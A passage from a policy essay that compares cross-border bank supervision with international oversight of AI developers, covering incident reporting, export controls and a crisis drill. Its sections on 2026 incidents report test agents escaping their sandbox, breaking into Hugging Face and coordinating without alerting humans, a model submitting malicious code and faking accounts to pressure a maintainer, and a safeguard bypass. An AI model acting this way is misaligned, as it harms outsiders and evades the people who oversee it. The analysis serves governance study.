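Home and host authorities, the banks and international lenders, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF), began meeting in Vienna in January 2009 to raise that confidence. Seventeen banking groups eventually promised to maintain their business in one or more of five countries that had IMF loans: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Hungary, Latvia, Romania and Serbia. Home governments agreed that parent banks could use public support to help their foreign subsidiaries. The World Bank and two European development banks pledged €24.5 billion for the region's banks and businesses.

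The feared mass withdrawal did not happen. Ralph De Haas and colleagues, economists mostly at one of those development banks, later found that foreign banks in the region generally cut lending more than domestic ones, but that those that had signed Vienna commitments were more stable lenders. They found no sign that these banks had compensated by cutting lending more elsewhere. The banks that signed may already have been more committed to the region, so the promises probably explain only part of the difference. The IMF's money also made the promises much easier to keep.

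The Vienna Initiative included the banks whose decisions would determine the outcome, and it asked each for a promise that the bank wanted to make if the others did. AI developers could face a similar choice after an accident. If agents escaped through a flaw in software that all the developers used, each might be willing to suspend risky tests until the flaw was fixed, provided its rivals did too. A home authority could collect those promises in a day if it had agreed on the procedure with the companies beforehand.

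### The agents that reached Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, two AI tests went wrong and affected outsiders who had not agreed to take part. In the larger incident, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models for developers.

An OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent was reaching the internet without permission, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, according to a congressional letter published by the Office of Representative Casar. OpenAI made repairs after the July alert and restarted its tests. The leaders who handled that alert did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

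The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems within days. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face stopped them, told law enforcement and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received a new alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests. It connected this to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day, eight weeks after its team first saw an agent online.

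European Commission officials told Foo (2026) that OpenAI had informed them before its public announcement, and that Anthropic had done the same before disclosing that its own models had broken into three companies' systems. It was less clear what authorities in the home country, the United States, knew. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether the company had notified federal authorities. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed on the disclosure, according to a news report republished by the Office of Representative Ted Lieu. American agencies may have known more than they said, but a foreign government could not have relied on them for a warning.

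The early accounts were also incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) described the agents as intensely focused on solving a test. The full report of 26 August showed a much larger operation. According to Casar's letter, about 1,200 agents had coordinated with one another, some 700 had joined the attack, and none had alerted a human. In an earlier letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026), members of Congress had to ask whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had detected the break-in first. Any system for sharing warnings has to allow for mistakes in early notices and require the sender to correct them.

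Publishing the incident quickly helped uncover others. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests and found three similar incidents and later a fourth (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). A private notice to one authority might not have led another company to look.

### The British institute's test

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to the institute's own report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but no harm resulted. During the test, the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off.

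A public authority ran this test, so requiring only companies to report to authorities would have covered only part of the problem. The maintainer of a software project and the people who install it can live anywhere. If the code had spread to a hospital in Chennai, India would have needed a warning from a British institute as much as from an American company. An institute that fears embarrassment has the same reason to delay a warning as a company does. Company A's college should therefore require its members to report their own accidents on the same terms as the developer, and ask another member to investigate each accident.

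### Who had to tell whom, and who could order a stop

OpenAI had no clear duty under American law to report the attack. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. But an official from that office told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law generally counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had to report the attack. LawAI, which compared the California law with similar ones in New York and Illinois, considers it "far from clear" whether the attack had to be reported.

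A Californian report might not have reached a foreign authority anyway. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but foreign authorities are not listed. The federal framework for testing models has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

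The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that the German wiki incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty applies once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI never released the internal model chiefly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not just an internal research model, also took part, which probably strengthens the case for a duty to report.

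A duty to report also has no effect until someone notices the incident. In the wiki case, outside researchers found out before OpenAI or the AI Office that agents had taken over a German website. At OpenAI in July, a deadline counted from when the company understood what had happened would have started on about the 20th, after Hugging Face had ended the attack. A better deadline would start at a sign that staff can recognise at once, such as a model reaching the internet from a test that should have no access. The authorities would then receive many reports of minor faults and would need enough staff to sort them.

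Only OpenAI could stop the agents by shutting down its test, and Hugging Face could only defend its own systems. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, which it later used to request information. US export controls could have kept foreigners from using a model, but they were a poor tool for ending a test inside an American company. As Rosenbacke and colleagues write, an outsider at most developers can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would bring in accredited auditors and create a federal post to oversee AI security.

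An authority can use a power to stop a test only if it hears of the problem while the test is running. A company can act much faster, so the authorities should first make sure that a named person at the company has the power to stop any test at any hour. They would use their own power if that person refuses or cannot be found.

### A drill for Company A

At 6 p.m. on a Friday in July, an alarm in San Francisco shows that someone is copying the weights of Company A's newest model from its servers in Ireland. It is 2 a.m. on Saturday in Dublin and London, and 6:30 a.m. in Delhi.

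Today's rules would require very little that weekend. California counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows five days for a first report on such a theft, so the authorities could lawfully hear nothing until Wednesday.

The Basel guidelines leave the handover unclear, so the college should agree on automatic triggers for it. These would include a suspected theft of weights, a model acting outside the company's systems without permission, and an attack using the model on a hospital, power company or similar service. Any core member could call the crisis group together without the home authority's agreement. False alarms would be fairly cheap. Suppose one costs $100,000 of officials' time, and a day's delay in responding to a real theft causes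 $50 million in preventable damage. Calling the group would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real theft is above 0.2%. These figures are invented, and too many calls would make people slow to answer, but the threshold should plainly be low.

The crisis group would add police and cybersecurity agencies to the core college, since an AI authority cannot arrest a thief or protect a power network. Ireland would join because the servers are there. The drill again assumes an American home authority with full legal powers.

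| | First hour | First day | First week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A** | Cuts the connection, saves its records and alerts every member of the college | Changes its passwords and keys, and checks its other copies of the weights | Explains how the thief got in and what it has repaired |
| **American home authority** | Opens a call and names one official to lead | Decides with the company which systems must stop, and asks the security agencies who the thief might be | Sends one shared account of the facts to the core every day, marking corrections |
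| **Irish police and cybersecurity agency** | Tell the company which evidence to preserve | Copy the servers' records, leaving the machines running where it is safe | Trace the stolen files and share the results under an agreement signed in advance |
| **EU AI Office** | Confirms receipt and names a contact | Finds out which essential services in the EU rely on Company A | Decides whether the company's other models need restrictions in the EU |
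| **UK AI Security Institute** | Confirms receipt and names a contact | Uses earlier test results to list what a thief could do with the model | Checks whether the proposed defences work against it |
| **India's AI and cybersecurity bodies** | Confirm receipt and name a contact | Warn banks and telephone companies about likely kinds of fraud | Report any attacks that seem to use the model |

The wider group, including New Zealand, would receive the first notice at the same time as the core group, then a short update each day. Unlike Credit Suisse's outer host supervisors, the wider group's members would not have to wait for the core group to finish.

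In the first hour of an incident, a subsidiary could be left without information, much as Lehman's cash sweep left its subsidiaries without cash. If Company A keeps all its access records in San Francisco and locks down its network there, the Dublin staff cannot tell the Irish police what the thief took. The subsidiary should hold a recent copy of the records and have the authority to disconnect its own servers. A deputy in Dublin should be able to act if no one in San Francisco answers the phone.

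During the first day, one country could act without warning the others, as when the parent company's filing left the London directors about an hour before the working day began. The home authority might order Company A to switch off every service, which could cut off a hospital in Lyon without affecting the thief, who already has a copy. To prevent this, members could adopt a rule based on the Key Attributes' short stay on contracts. For the first 48 hours, no member would order a worldwide shutdown, seize servers or publish details of the theft without first telling the others. A member could act without notice to stop ongoing copying or to protect life.

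The authorities could also discover a legal obstacle in the middle of a crisis, as financial authorities did with the Barclays vote. Irish law might require a court order before police could send records to the FBI, and American export controls might prevent the home authority from describing the model's capabilities to India. Lawyers should look for these problems before the drill and draft the orders and permissions in advance. The drill should also include one obstacle the lawyers have not seen, because they will not find them all.

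By the end of the week, Company A could face a smaller version of Lehman's 75 proceedings. The FBI, the Irish police, the AI Office and perhaps a Californian prosecutor would each want to interview the same staff and see the same records. Each has a separate legal duty, so no agreement could merge their investigations. They could still share one set of verified copies of the records and one timetable for interviews, which would leave Company A's engineers some time to repair the flaw.

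The authorities should run the drill once a year, starting on an unannounced weekend and without the official who would normally lead it. Company A should stop a test and disconnect a server while they watch. Observers from a country outside the core should record how long it takes for every member to confirm the notice and how many orders contradict one another. The drill may reveal the most on Saturday afternoon, when the organisers privately tell the American authority that the thief also copied a second, more dangerous model, and time how long that authority takes to tell the hosts.

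## When one country acts alone

Colleges and crisis plans depend on each authority trusting the others to keep their commitments. An authority that loses this trust uses its own legal powers to protect its own residents. In the autumn of 2008, Belgium and the Netherlands went from a joint rescue of the Fortis group to separate ones in four days, although their supervisors had worked together for years.

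### Fortis

Fortis was a banking and insurance group with €876 billion of assets and large subsidiaries in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Its home supervisor was Belgium's. In 2007 Fortis and two other banks bought ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, and by the summer of 2008 investors doubted that Fortis could pay for its share. Big customers began to withdraw their deposits in late September. On Friday 26 September the board expected Fortis to be €30 billion short of cash when markets opened on Monday, according to Yale New Bagehot's *Belgium*, a case study of the rescue.

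Officials from the three countries and the European Central Bank negotiated over the weekend and announced a plan worth €11.2 billion on 29 September. Belgium was to provide €4.7 billion, the Netherlands €4 billion and Luxembourg €2.5 billion. Even under this joint plan, each government would put its money only into the bank in its own country.

Customers kept withdrawing money, and the Dutch government could not find a buyer for Fortis's part of ABN AMRO. On 3 October it nationalised all of the group's Dutch operations for €16.8 billion. The Dutch prime minister said that most of the problems were in the Belgian bank and that the purchase would insulate the Dutch business from them. Two days later Belgium bought almost all the remaining shares in the Belgian bank for another €4.7 billion. It announced that it would sell three-quarters of the bank to BNP Paribas of France, which also took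 over the Luxembourg business. A court challenge by Fortis's shareholders delayed the sale until May 2009.

According to a 2010 report published by the Bank for International Settlements, the Dutch and Belgian supervisors had a long-standing relationship and shared information, but they assessed the situation differently and did not feel the same urgency. More information might therefore not have kept them acting together. A Dutch parliamentary inquiry later concluded that both governments had acted extremely late and agreed to pay too much in the first plan. It called for a single, powerful European supervisor. The European Central Bank has supervised the euro area's largest banks since 2014, and researchers at Yale think the joint plan might have survived under that system.

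The split was not a disaster, since depositors in all three countries kept their money and Belgium made a €900 million profit when it sold its remaining 25% stake in the Belgian bank in 2013. But both governments could afford to buy their part of the group, and each part was a separate company that could run without the others. Few host countries could count on meeting both conditions.

A split was not inevitable. On 9 October 2008, Belgium, France and Luxembourg jointly guaranteed the borrowing of Dexia, a bank that operated in all three countries. Belgium covered 60.5% of the guarantee, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%, so each government knew its share of any loss. The three Fortis governments had never agreed on such shares. Dexia needed a second rescue three years later and was broken up.

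### Ring-fencing before a crisis

Ring-fencing is any measure that keeps a group's resources in a country for that country's residents. The British order that froze Landsbanki's assets in 2008 was an emergency example. Host countries now do much of their ring-fencing in advance, by making a foreign bank open a subsidiary instead of a branch, requiring the local office to hold its own capital and cash, or limiting how much that office can lend to its parent.

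Hosts have a legal reason to do this. The Basel Committee's *Report and recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2009) points out that national laws on failing banks mostly aim to minimise losses to people in their own country.

The United States once relied a good deal on home supervisors. From 2001 the Federal Reserve let the American holding companies of well-run foreign banks operate without meeting its own capital rules, reasoning that the parent banks would support them. The United States changed its approach after foreign banks needed large emergency loans from the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis, and the EU followed with rules of its own.

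| Rule | Which banks it covers | What they must do | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intermediate holding company | Foreign groups with at least $100 billion of assets worldwide and $50 billion in the US, not counting branches | Put their US subsidiaries under one American company that meets US capital, liquidity and stress-test rules | July 2016 |
| EU intermediate parent | Non-EU groups with at least two banks or investment firms in the EU and €40 billion of assets there, counting branches | Put their EU subsidiaries under one EU parent, or in some cases two | December 2023 |
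| EU rules for branches of non-EU banks | All such branches, with stricter rules for those that have at least €5 billion of assets or take significant retail deposits | Hold capital and cash locally, and report to the host | January 2027 |

The American rule originally applied to groups with $50 billion in assets worldwide. In 2019, the Federal Reserve adopted a $100 billion threshold for its stricter standards for foreign banks.

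American regulators proposed further changes in March 2026. According to the law firm Debevoise (2026), the changes would end an exemption that lets the holding companies avoid calculating their capital under the more complex rules for the largest American banks. The holding companies would have to follow the capital rules in the same way as American holding companies, but the rules would become less strict. Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026) estimates a net fall of 3% in required core capital for many of the holding companies.

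Under the EU's new rules, a branch in the stricter class must hold capital worth 2.5% of its liabilities or €10 million, whichever is greater. It must also have enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals. Host supervisors can order a branch to become a subsidiary, and they must consider doing so if a group's EU branches together reach €40 billion of assets. Non-EU banks will also generally need a branch before they can lend to people in the EU or take their deposits, unless the customer approaches them first.

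### A solvent group with an insolvent part

Suppose Singapore has made the Toronto bank turn its local branch into a subsidiary, and the Chilean subsidiary then loses $5 billion. The table is in billions of dollars and leaves out the three companies' ownership stakes in one another.

| | Assets | Debts | Capital before the loss | Capital after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 60 | 54 | 6 | 6 |
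| Singapore | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Chile | 20 | 18 | 2 | −3 |
| Whole group | 100 | 90 | 10 | 5 |

The group is still solvent. If money can move between its companies, the Toronto company sends the Chilean company 3 and the Singapore company sends it 1. The Chilean company then has capital of 1, and all three stay open. If Canada and Singapore forbid the transfers, the Chilean company fails with debts of 18 and assets of 15. Its creditors lose 3, while 8 of capital stays in the other two companies.

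Ring-fencing also requires more capital in total. To survive a loss of 5 in any one of the three countries, this group needs 5 if it can move the money and 15 if each company must hold its own. Banks pass on some of that cost by lending less or charging more.

Suppose instead that Toronto loses 12, which makes the whole group insolvent by 2. Without ring-fencing, Toronto can draw cash from Singapore and Chile in its last days, as Lehman's parent did from London, and depositors in Singapore and Chile may share the loss. With ring-fencing, those depositors are safe. Toronto's creditors are short by 6 at first, and by 2 once administrators have sold the two healthy subsidiaries for 4. A host therefore gains from ring-fencing when the loss arises abroad, but suffers when the loss arises within its own borders and other countries have also ring-fenced.

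As a compromise, the Financial Stability Board's 2015 standard requires the world's most important banks to place in each major foreign subsidiary 75% to 90% of the loss-absorbing resources the subsidiary would need if it stood alone. The parent can send the rest wherever a loss occurs. This division seems sensible because a host that already holds most of the money has less reason to seize more in a panic.

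### The export controls of June 2026

The AI case began with the home government. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations in its Project Glasswing, which used it to secure software. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

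At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, barring foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using either model without a licence. The ban covered companies incorporated abroad, people living in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, and was threatened with criminal charges if it did not, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

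Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 had returned for a set of American organisations, and that the company was still talking to the government about access for foreign partners. A few days later, India was still waiting for access.

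### The disputed grounds

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

The government considered this very serious. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to the administration's account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version.

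Anthropic disputed this. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. It still trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could repeat its comparison with other models. The company also reports that the Commerce Department's testing unit found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government did not publish comparable evidence. An official told Axios that the order was also meant to keep the model locked until the government had strengthened its own security. Better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have removed that concern. When the controls ended, it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce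 Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

The legal grounds were also weak. The letter relied on a rule about military intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet is an export at all, since the user receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department's best reply is that a foreign rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers.

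Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible but notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. Four members of the House also sent Lutnick twelve questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), including whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had judged them by the same standard.

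### How other governments reacted

*Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that European members of Project Glasswing lost the model without notice or a date for its return. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called the danger a shared challenge and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission then negotiated with the White House over access, since Anthropic could not restore it.

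Britain asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Its institute had worked on the model and had a memorandum with its American counterpart, but neither protected Britain, because a different part of the US government made the decision on national security grounds.

India asked the United States to promise not to cut off AI technology abruptly. American officials gave assurances in late June, according to news reports collected in the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). In France, politicians as politically far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for Europe to depend less on American AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

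Some observers thought this reaction misread the order. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a legitimate or mistaken response to a security problem, but was not a deliberate move against allies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials wanted the model off the market for everyone and used export controls because they had no law for that purpose.

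The order's origins fit that reading fairly well, since officials had first asked Anthropic to pause the release altogether. The way they relaxed it fits less well, because American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first while foreign partners had to wait.

### How far this was ring-fencing

The order resembled ring-fencing. A government used its power over a company within its borders to protect its own people, used nationality as the dividing line, and did not consult the other authorities. The order also made those authorities want their own resources, much as the 2008 crisis made host supervisors want local capital.

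But a bank's money is limited. A dollar that stays in Santiago cannot repay a depositor in Toronto, so a country that ring-fences a bank keeps money for its residents that people elsewhere would otherwise have used. An Indian company that uses Fable 5 takes nothing from Americans except some computing power. So the American government could justify the order only by the harm that foreign users might do. Such an order can also protect people abroad, because a criminal who misuses a model may attack a hospital in any country.

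The home authority's incentives also change when an order cuts off only foreigners. In the earlier case, American officials were too lenient about releasing Company A's models because the US received most of the gain. Here they can be too strict, because most of the loss falls abroad. Suppose foreign access to the model is worth $100 million a day, of which $30 million goes to Company A as profit and $70 million to users abroad. An official who counts only Americans will end that access once the expected harm to Americans exceeds $30 million a day, even though the world as a whole would lose $100 million a day.

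In June this incentive was weaker because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones, so Americans lost the models too and had reason to complain. Next time they may not lose access. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy so that it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. Better records would have let it keep serving Americans in June, and would make it easier for a government to cut off only foreigners.

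The settlement also widened the gap between the home country and host countries. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside the government's testers, computing power for research, and threat reports before publication. It made no similar promises to the EU, Britain or India in that announcement, though it hoped the arrangement could become a template for global coordination.

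Company A's college could not stop the United States from using its own export law, but its members could agree on what each must do for the others when it acts alone. A reasonable rule would require the authority issuing an order to explain its reasons to the core within two days, review the order every week, and exempt hospitals and other essential services on a list drawn up in advance. The government showed in the 26 June letter that it could exempt named organisations, but doing so took two weeks, partly because nobody had prepared a list.

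### What a host can do by itself

A host authority faces two dangers, and few measures help with both. Company A might offer people in the host country an unsafe model, or the American government might suddenly cut off their access to one they depend on.

| Measure | Main cost to the host | How Company A could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | The company may launch late or stay away | Serve users over the internet without an office, or through a reseller |
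| Restriction or withdrawal of a model | Users lose it, including those who rely on it to find flaws in their own software | Keep using it internally, or release a slightly different version |
| Local hosting | Data centres, power and chips, and another place from which thieves can steal the weights | Host an older model locally and serve the newest from Texas |
| Own testing capacity | Tens of millions of dollars a year and scarce staff | Refuse access before release, or change the model after the test |
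| A second supplier | A weaker model, and the work of preparing to switch | It has no means of evasion, though it can make switching expensive |

**Conditions on market access** work best for a large market. The EU could adapt its new rule for banks and make Company A open a properly staffed office before selling there. The company would probably comply, because a quarter of its users are in the EU. India has 20% of the users but may bring in little revenue, so Company A might leave rather than pay for an office. New Zealand, with 0.4%, could achieve little unless it joined other small countries in setting the same conditions. Requiring a month's notice before the company withdraws a model would do little against an American order that takes effect in 90 minutes.

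**Restriction or withdrawal** is the strongest measure against an unsafe model. Article 93 of the AI Act already gives the Commission this power. The AI Office can first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make any resulting promises binding. A withdrawal would take Company A's model from 100 million people in the EU, so the Commission would want strong evidence first. Restriction or withdrawal would not have helped in June, even if the Commission's enforcement powers had been in force, because the act gives the Commission no power to make a developer keep supplying a model.

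**Local hosting** gives a host authority servers it can inspect and a company it can order to preserve records. But it may also strengthen the home government's legal position if that government wants to cut off access. Rozenshtein thinks American export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, and much less clearly to remote use. Hosting a copy in Mumbai would mean sending the weights abroad, and the controls can also apply to later transfers within the foreign country. Company A would have to obey an order to disable its Indian servers, and an independent Indian operator that kept the servers running would risk American penalties.

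The chips would often be American as well. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The easiest way for a host there to get a data centre would be to let an American company own it. Europe has a more basic problem, since it lacks large data centres and the power stations to run them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

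**A host's own testing capacity** is probably the best value. The British institute's budget is roughly $80 million a year, judging by the reported comparison with its American counterpart, and several smaller countries could share such a body. Company A cannot prevent officials from testing the public version of its model, but it could refuse to show them the model before release or give them a version with different safeguards. A host should therefore combine testing with a condition on market access and repeat the tests after each major update.

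India's IT ministry has also begun using models other than Mythos to look for flaws in critical government software. The ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, described these models as "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos" (Gupta, 2026, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*). This testing reduces the damage that a model like Mythos could do, whoever is using it, but it does not show whether Mythos itself is safe.

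A second supplier that answers to a different government is the best protection against a cut-off. Another American company may not be enough. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on the day the US government relaxed the order on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

Indian companies are considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which no government can switch off once a company has downloaded them. However, the companies would have to check the models for security flaws themselves, and Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant, told Gupta that the US might treat widespread use as a geopolitical signal. Building a national model would cost far more. One Indian proposal is for a fund of ₹500 billion a year, about $5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s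 model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

Most users need only a substitute they have already tested. Suppose a hospital group in Chennai would lose $1 million for each day without Company A's model, and each year there is a 10% chance of a cut-off lasting about 19 days, as June's did. Its expected loss is $1.9 million a year. If a weaker substitute would prevent 65% of that loss, keeping one ready would be worth up to about $1.2 million a year to the group. Gupta reports that companies that switch are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat their performance tests, retraining and certification. So Company A would have its own reason to ask the American government for notice and exemptions before another order.

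## Choosing between a college and other international arrangements

A substitute model protects a hospital in Chennai if the American government cuts off Company A's service, but not if criminals elsewhere use Company A's newest model to attack the hospital's computers. To reduce the danger of such an attack, India has to influence how American officials supervise the company. A college is one way to do this. The alternatives differ mainly in how much control each country would give up over its own companies.

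### The financial trilemma

In *The Financial Trilemma* (2011), the Dutch economist Dirk Schoenmaker argued that governments can have any two, but not all three, of the things they want: a stable financial system, banks that operate freely across borders, and national control over bank supervision and rescues.

Suppose that rescuing a bank costs $10 billion and prevents $15 billion of damage. If all the damage would fall on the bank's home country, its government gains $5 billion by paying for the rescue. Now suppose the bank has expanded, so that half the damage would fall at home and a quarter in each of two host countries. The home government would pay $10 billion to avoid a loss of $7.5 billion, and either host would pay $10 billion to avoid a loss of $3.75 billion. No government will rescue the bank alone, although the three together would still gain $5 billion.

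In general, if a rescue costs *C* and prevents damage *D*, and the home country would suffer a share *s* of that damage, its government pays only if

*sD* > *C*

The world as a whole gains whenever *D* > *C*. As the bank expands abroad, *s* falls, and in this example the home government stops paying once *s* drops below two-thirds.

The three governments could split the cost of a rescue in proportion to the damage each would suffer, and all of them would gain. But if they start negotiating when the bank is already failing, each has a reason to play down its own losses and wait for the others to pay. To avoid this, they can ring-fence the bank, so that its company in each country has its own capital and each government deals mostly with damage at home, but this gives up some of the benefit of international banking. Or they can agree in advance to decide jointly and pay fixed shares, which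 gives up national control. If they do neither, they keep both international banks and national control, but some banks that should have been saved fail.

The first part of this argument applies quite well to AI. In the earlier example, delaying a model with a 4% chance of causing serious harm was worthwhile for the world as a whole but not for the United States, which would bear most of the cost of the delay but only a quarter of the harm.

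Ring-fencing, however, works much less well for AI than for banks. A loss in Toronto need not affect a Chilean subsidiary that has its own capital, but if India blocks Company A, people abroad can still use the model to attack Indian banks. Blocking works against harm that depends on local use, such as bad medical advice to Indian patients. For attacks that cross borders, giving up access to the model adds little safety, so governments face a starker choice between safety and national control.

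The trilemma also matters less when safety measures are cheap. Suppose an American authority costs $100 million a year and its inspections prevent $2 billion of harm worldwide. The United States receives a quarter of that benefit, or $500 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the authority alone. National control can therefore work for much routine inspection. It fails when safety requires an expensive decision, such as holding back a profitable model for several months.

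### When a college is enough

A college leaves control with national authorities, so it suits problems that countries can solve by informing and persuading one another. It works best if the home authority has legal power over the company and enough staff to use it. BCCI's college lacked such an authority, and Company A's would lack one at present. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision began by agreement and that statute made it binding only later, which suggests that a college could start before Congress legislates. That is a fair reason to start early, but the voluntary American scheme that covered Lehman Brothers shows how badly a system can fail if it remains voluntary.

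A college also needs its members' interests to be fairly close, as they are on preventing accidents that would damage power networks everywhere. Members will often disagree about delaying a model, and India's objections will then have little influence unless it has other leverage, such as control over access to its market.

The members must also be able to trust one another with secrets, and India and the United States would have to build that trust gradually.

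Finally, each college is organised around one company, so separate colleges could miss risks that build up across several developers unless the home authority compared what it learned in each. Mehta (2026) argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that most proposals for overseeing AI deal with individual models and neglect these risks. For example, a trick that gets around one company's safeguards may work on similar systems elsewhere. Developers may also share cloud providers, training data and software for running agents. Mehta wants a public coordinator in each jurisdiction to collect reports from all developers and look for such patterns.

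### Four alternatives

The table compares the college with four other arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it needs | What it would fix | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | A capable home authority and members who trust one another | Hosts' lack of information | The home authority can still ignore hosts |
| One supervisor for several countries | A common law, a common court and governments willing to be outvoted | National bias among its members | Developers based outside the group |
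| Certification of jurisdictions | An agreed standard, inspectors and governments willing to restrict trade | Weak home authorities | Countries too important to exclude |
| International agency | A treaty or firm agreement, money and access to companies | The lack of a neutral assessor | Governments that refuse to let it in |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Comparable methods and confidence in the testers | Duplicate work | Disagreement about how much risk to accept |

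The clearest example of one supervisor for several countries is the European Central Bank (ECB). Since November 2014 it has directly supervised the euro area's most important banks, which include most of those with more than €30 billion of assets. A team of ECB and national staff examines each bank, and the team's leader normally comes from outside the bank's home country. The ECB's decisions bind the bank and the national supervisors, so Belgian and Dutch officials can no longer act on separate conclusions about a bank like Fortis.

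Even in the euro area, governments were more willing to share decisions than money. They created a joint supervisor but left deposit insurance to individual countries, so a host government could still lose money if a foreign bank moved cash out of its local subsidiary.

The EU has already built something similar for AI, since the AI Office acts for 27 countries at once. Other countries could agree to follow its decisions, as New Zealand might for Company A. Bulgaria did something similar in banking when it put its largest banks under ECB supervision in October 2020, more than five years before it adopted the euro. This would give small countries far more influence than they have alone, but it would create a joint authority only for host countries. A joint home authority would require Congress to let foreign officials outvote Americans on an American company, and nothing in American politics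 suggests that it would.

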